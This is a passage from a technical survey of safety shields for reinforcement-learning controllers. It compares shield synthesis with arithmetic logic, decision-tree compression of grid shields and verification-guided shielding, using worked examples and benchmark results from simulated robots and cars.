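The limit of $N$ steps makes this guarantee much weaker than that of a controlled invariant set. With $N = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the probability that the system stays in the set for 100 steps might be only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the system leaves the set, the procedure ends or resets the run, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible for a physical system. The method also needs an initial safe set.

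Its main premise is that the system is a linear MDP, meaning that the probability distribution of the next state is always a weighted sum of the same finitely many unknown measures, with weights that are known functions of the state and action. Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, using 108 such functions. The premise cannot hold exactly for this car because its motion is deterministic. The state and action fully determine the next state, and weighted sums of 108 measures cannot represent infinitely many different next states, each with probability 1. The experiment also set the margin with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical confidence level.

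The shield nevertheless worked well in this test. For each of two learning algorithms, it raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the top of the hill rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 for the other, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast movements that the climb requires. With only 30 shielded runs per algorithm, the true share of runs with a violation could still be almost one in ten, at 95% confidence.

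## Can one shield combine the strengths of both?

Automaton shields can enforce rules about the past, while programmatic shields can use exact numbers and need little memory. Several methods published in 2024 and 2025 try to combine these advantages. One adds arithmetic to the logic from which the game is built. Another converts a solved game into a decision tree. A third verifies parts of the network first, so the shield has to run only where verification fails.

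### Adding arithmetic to the logic

The designer of an automaton shield normally has to translate numerical requirements into labels by hand. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) automates this step. In its logic, a basic fact can be a numerical condition such as $y \le x$. The "theory" fixes the type of number and the permitted operations, for example integers with addition.

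Their running example has an integer input $x$ from the environment and an integer output $y$ from the policy. Two rules apply at every step:

$$G\big((x < 10) \rightarrow X(y > 9)\big), \qquad G\big((x \ge 10) \rightarrow (y \le x)\big).$$

If the input is below 10, the next output must be above 9. If the input is 10 or more, the current output must not exceed the input. A controller that always outputs 10 satisfies both rules.

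To get a finite game, the method replaces the conditions $x<10$, $y>9$ and $y \le x$ with three true-or-false variables. These variables depend on each other. If $x$ is 5, for example, $y$ cannot be both above 9 and at most $x$, but a game that ignored this would let the controller choose both. The method therefore uses a solver to find which combinations the controller can achieve for each input, and groups inputs that allow the same combinations.

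| Input | Outputs the controller can choose between |
|---|---|
| $x \le 8$ | At most $x$; above $x$ but at most 9; above 9 |
| $x = 9$ | At most 9; above 9 |
| $x \ge 10$ | At most 9; from 10 to $x$; above $x$ |

The environment now has three moves instead of infinitely many, and the controller has at most three answers to each. An ordinary game solver can handle this finite game. Unlike a grid, the reduction doesn't make the problem harder for the controller, which has a winning strategy in the finite game exactly when it has one for the numerical specification.

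At run time, the shield finds the group that contains the current input, and a finite-state machine determines which combinations are safe. If the policy's output doesn't fit any of them, a solver computes a number that does. Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the policy outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs are safe. At the fifth step, the output must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

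### Which theories are decidable?

For each possible group of inputs, the solver has to decide whether any input belongs to it. Let $f_c(x,y)$ mean that $x$ and $y$ produce exactly the combination $c$ of true and false conditions. A set $r$ of combinations describes a real group if

$$\exists x\,\Big(\bigwedge_{c \in r} \exists y\, f_c(x,y) \ \wedge \bigwedge_{c \notin r} \forall y\, \neg f_c(x,y)\Big).$$

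In words, some input must make every combination in $r$ achievable and every other combination impossible. The reduction works for any theory in which an algorithm can decide formulas of the form "there are values of some variables such that, for all values of the others, a condition holds". Integers with addition qualify, as do real numbers with addition and multiplication, but integers with both operations do not.

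Whether a shield exists can depend on whether the variables are integers or real numbers. Suppose the second rule required $y < x$ instead of $y \le x$. If the environment chose 9 and then 10, the second output would have to be above 9 and below 10. No integer satisfies this, so there is no shield over the integers, but with real numbers the controller could output 9.5.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for such sequences automatically in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, and illustrate the method with a nearly identical example. They write out the rules for $k$ steps and ask a solver whether some sequence of inputs violates them whatever the outputs are. In this example, one step is too short to find a problem, but two are enough. A designer can learn much more from two numbers than from a complete strategy for the environment. A fixed sequence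 doesn't always exist, because the environment may need to react to earlier outputs, so the method can also search for explanations in which later inputs depend on those outputs.

The reduction can require a lot of computation when the specification has many numerical conditions. With $m$ conditions, there are $2^m$ combinations of truth values and $2^{2^m}$ sets of these combinations. That makes 256 sets for three conditions and about 4.3 billion for five. Most of these sets don't correspond to any input, and a good algorithm doesn't have to try them all.

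It can also leave out groups that give the controller strictly more freedom than another group does. In the example, it could treat inputs of 8 or less like the input 9. This doesn't affect whether a shield exists, but it makes the shield stricter. For an input of 0, an output of 2 may be safe, but the simplified shield would replace it with a number such as −1.

### Choosing the closest safe output

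The programmatic shield of Zhu and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with the fallback program's action, however different the two are. A solver can instead look for the safe output $y'$ closest to the policy's output $y$:

$$\text{for every safe } z, \quad |y' - y| \le |z - y|.$$

Suppose the previous input was below 10, the current input is 15, and the policy outputs 20. Any integer from 10 to 15 is safe, so the shield outputs 15.

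Rodríguez and colleagues make closeness a soft constraint, which the solver satisfies only when doing so breaks no safety rule. This matters for real numbers because there may be no closest safe value. For example, if the safe values are those above 9 and the policy outputs 8, then 9.1 is safe, but 9.01 is closer, and there is always another safe value closer still.

On 13 specifications, the solver took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce a safe output and 0.171 milliseconds to produce the closest one. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues, which handled only linear arithmetic over the reals, took 0.557 milliseconds. These times are short enough for many controllers, but the specifications were small.

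A solver running inside a controller may also fail to finish on a device with little memory, and it may return different answers to the same query. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) therefore computes the necessary formulas in advance. For each group of inputs and each combination the controller may choose for that group, it synthesizes a function from the input to a suitable output. For example, if the output must be from 10 to $x$, the function can be $y = x$. The resulting program is deterministic and needs no solver. Its form is close to that of a programmatic shield, with a finite-state machine that selects the formula to use.

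### Adding the robot's motion

The rules in the example don't connect one input to the next. A shield for a robot needs rules that do, because the robot's next position depends on its current position and action. Formulas can express this dependence if they are allowed to refer to exact numbers from the previous step, as in $x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t$, but then no algorithm can decide for every specification whether a shield exists.

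Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by dividing the positions into finitely many regions. For each region $r$, they use the rule

$$G\big((x + a \in r) \rightarrow X(x \in r)\big).$$

All the numbers in this formula belong to the same step, so the question is decidable again. The approach requires known, deterministic dynamics for the safety-relevant variables.

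The new rule gives the region of the next position but not the exact position within it. As with the water tank's one-litre bands, the shield remains safe but may forbid more actions than necessary.

### Checking that a safe action always exists

A specification is realizable if the controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. For the robot, Kim and colleagues require a safe action for every combination of sensor readings and shield memory state. They check this before deployment by treating the readings and the memory as set by the environment, and only the action as set by the controller. The check may be too strict, because it includes combinations that a shielded robot would never reach.

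The main test is a simulated robot that has to reach a target without a map. It measures distances in 23 directions, about 15 degrees apart. At each step it turns and then moves forwards or backwards. It has no momentum, so a shield for collisions only needs to check one step ahead, unlike the shield for the car near the cliff.

Collision rules alone can leave a robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues add a memory of recent positions and actions, and forbid the robot from repeating an action in the same place while that action is still in memory. They compare positions and actions by dividing both into cells. If the action cells are large and the memory is long, the robot can run out of safe actions it hasn't tried.

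In tests with 3 action cells and a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of actions in 336 of 500 episodes. With 30 cells and the same memory, it never ran out, but the realizability check showed that it could. Testing could easily miss this, because 500 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

The next table shows how two policies performed with shields that had passed the check. The second policy is the first without its distance readings.

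| Shield | Trained policy: success / collision | Without distance readings: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 3% | 22% / 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% / 0% | 47% / 1% |
| Both, with the closest safe turn | 92% / 0% | 69% / 1% |

The loop rules and the choice of the closest turn helped the weaker policy most, because the shield had to correct it so often. Some collisions remained despite the guarantee, and Kim and colleagues attribute them to what the sensors miss. At one metre, neighbouring beams are about 26 centimetres apart, so the robot may not detect a narrow obstacle or a corner.

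In a second test, four simulated agents had to cross to opposite sides of a map while keeping a minimum distance from each other. Four policies that had not learned to avoid collisions succeeded in 53 to 66% of runs. With the shield, they succeeded in 93 to 97% of runs and had no collisions. The shield had complete information about all the agents in this test.

Kim and colleagues don't claim that their shield works in real time. If the search for the closest action takes too long, the shield stops it and uses any safe action that a simpler search finds.

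### Turning a solved game into a decision tree

A grid shield stores the allowed actions for each cell separately, although neighbouring cells often have the same ones. Uppaal Coshy, the 2025 tool by Brorholt and colleagues, merges such cells and stores the result as a decision tree. Each branching point compares one state variable with a constant, and each leaf contains a set of allowed actions.

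The scalar system from earlier, $x' = 1.2x + a + d$, shows how this works. With cells of width 0.1, the winning region from −2 up to 2 contains 40 cells. They merge into five regions:

| State | Allowed pushes |
|---|---|
| From −2 up to −1.5 | 0.5 |
| From −1.5 up to −1.1 | 0 and 0.5 |
| From −1.1 up to 1.1 | −0.5, 0 and 0.5 |
| From 1.1 up to 1.5 | −0.5 and 0 |
| From 1.5 up to 2 | −0.5 |

A program can choose among these regions with four comparisons. If the cells were 0.01 wide, there would be 400 of them but still only five regions, with slightly different boundaries.

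In more dimensions, the regions are boxes. The algorithm starts with one cell and tries to extend it along one axis at a time, subject to three rules:

1. Every cell in the enlarged box must have the same set of allowed actions.
2. The box must not overlap a region that the algorithm has already finished.
3. The box must not cut through another existing region in a way that leaves a remainder that isn't a box.

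If an extension breaks either of the first two rules, the algorithm stops extending the box along that axis. If it breaks the last rule, the algorithm first tries to extend the box further to cover the rest of the region it would have cut. Once no axis is left, the algorithm starts another box. The last rule prevents a merge from increasing the total number of regions. It matters only when the input already contains larger regions, because an extension on an ordinary grid always takes in whole cells.

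The method is greedy, so it may not find the smallest tree. The reductions are nevertheless large:

| System | Cells | Regions | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Electrical converter | 136,800 | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s |

The figure for the ball is somewhat inflated because half of its cells represent a ball that has already stopped. These cells are all unsafe, so they are easy to merge. The other half still shrinks by a factor of about 240.

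Boxes fit slanted or curved boundaries poorly. If a diagonal line separates safe from unsafe states on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the merged regions form a staircase of about 100 boxes, and a finer grid needs more. A programmatic shield can describe such a boundary with a single inequality, such as $v^2 \le 10x$ for the car.

The tree is readable code that allows exactly the same actions as the grid in every state, so it has the same guarantee. If sampling missed a transition, the tree will contain the same mistake as the grid. Uppaal Coshy also samples random effects, such as the ball's loss of speed in a bounce, at random. This lets the tool handle more kinds of model, but random samples can miss rare outcomes.

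The evidence for safety is therefore statistical. Without a shield, a policy that learned to minimize the number of hits never hit the ball, and it failed in all 10,000 test runs. When trained with the compact shield, the policy hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes and had no failures in 10,000 runs. At 99% confidence, at most 0.053% of its runs fail.

### Verifying the network first

A shield normally checks every action, although most actions need no correction. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) look for inputs on which the network is provably safe and switch the shield off for those inputs.

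In the earlier room example, the invariant runs from about 17.5 to 26.5 degrees. Suppose a verifier proves that the network never changes the temperature by more than 2 degrees in one step. The shield is then unnecessary between 19.6 and 24.4 degrees, because a change of at most 2 degrees cannot take the room out of the invariant.

This verification is easier than proving the whole control loop safe, because the verifier checks only one decision at a time and the shield's rules cover what happens over many steps. The problem is still NP-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case.

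The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into boxes, and use random samples to estimate in which boxes the network always obeys the rules.
2. Verify the boxes that seem safe with Marabou, a tool that either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample.
3. Merge the remaining boxes into fewer, larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which leads only to unnecessary checks.
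4. Describe the merged boxes with a logical formula, and simplify it if possible.
5. Synthesize a shield, and run it only when the current input is in one of the merged boxes.

Corsi and colleagues tested this on two simulated navigation tasks. In the simpler one, Particle World, they trained more than 250 networks and selected the best five. None of the five had a collision in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Preparation took one and a half to two and a half hours per network, almost all of it for formal verification. Merging also mattered because step 2 left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, and searching that many at every time step would have cancelled much of the reduction in computation.

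| | Particle World | Navigation without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with the shield always on, relative to no shield | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Running time with verification first | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 28.6 to 44.5% | 1.3 to 61.7% |
| Time saved | 40.7 to 64.8% | 20.5 to 71.1% |

The benefit in the second task depended on the network. All five networks had the same structure and training method, but one needed the shield in 1.3% of steps and another in 61.7%. Corsi and colleagues also skipped formal verification for this task, so those results have only the probabilistic guarantee from the first step. They left the logical formula out of the timed runs for both tasks because it was slightly slower than checking the boxes directly.

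The time savings are large mainly because the shield was slow, as it had to check 1,000 formulas at every step. The polynomial shields of Zhu and colleagues added at most about a fifth to the running time, so there would be much less time to save, and looking up the box could take longer than running the shield.

The method also gives up a major advantage of shields, because engineers have to repeat the verification each time they retrain the network. This makes it impractical during training, when the network changes constantly. Marabou also supports only some types of network.

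### Which differences remain?

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Logic with arithmetic | A game can produce exact numerical actions and still enforce rules about the past | Motion over several steps still requires finite regions |
| Decision tree | A solved game becomes a compact, readable program | The grid, its finite set of actions and any missing transitions |
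| Verification first | The shield runs less often | The limits of the underlying shield, and a new dependence on the network |

All three still depend on a model. Uppaal Coshy needs a simulator, and the other two need someone to express the relevant motion as logical rules.

The decision tree also doesn't limit the growth of the grid during synthesis, because the tool must solve the full game before it can merge any cells. Verifying the network first adds a similar problem, since the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

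Logic with arithmetic scales better. Dividing each of the robot's 23 distance readings into ten intervals would produce a grid of $10^{23}$ cells, whereas the collision rules only compare the readings with thresholds and with the robot's intended movement. The amount of computation therefore depends more on the number and complexity of these rules than on the number of readings.

This advantage is greatest when a designer can write down the safe actions directly, as for a robot that can stop at once. For the car approaching the cliff, the specification would have to include the braking condition $v^2 \le 10x$. The method can enforce this condition but doesn't derive it from the car's equations of motion, so someone has to supply it. Otherwise, the designer would have to divide position and speed into regions, as in a grid.
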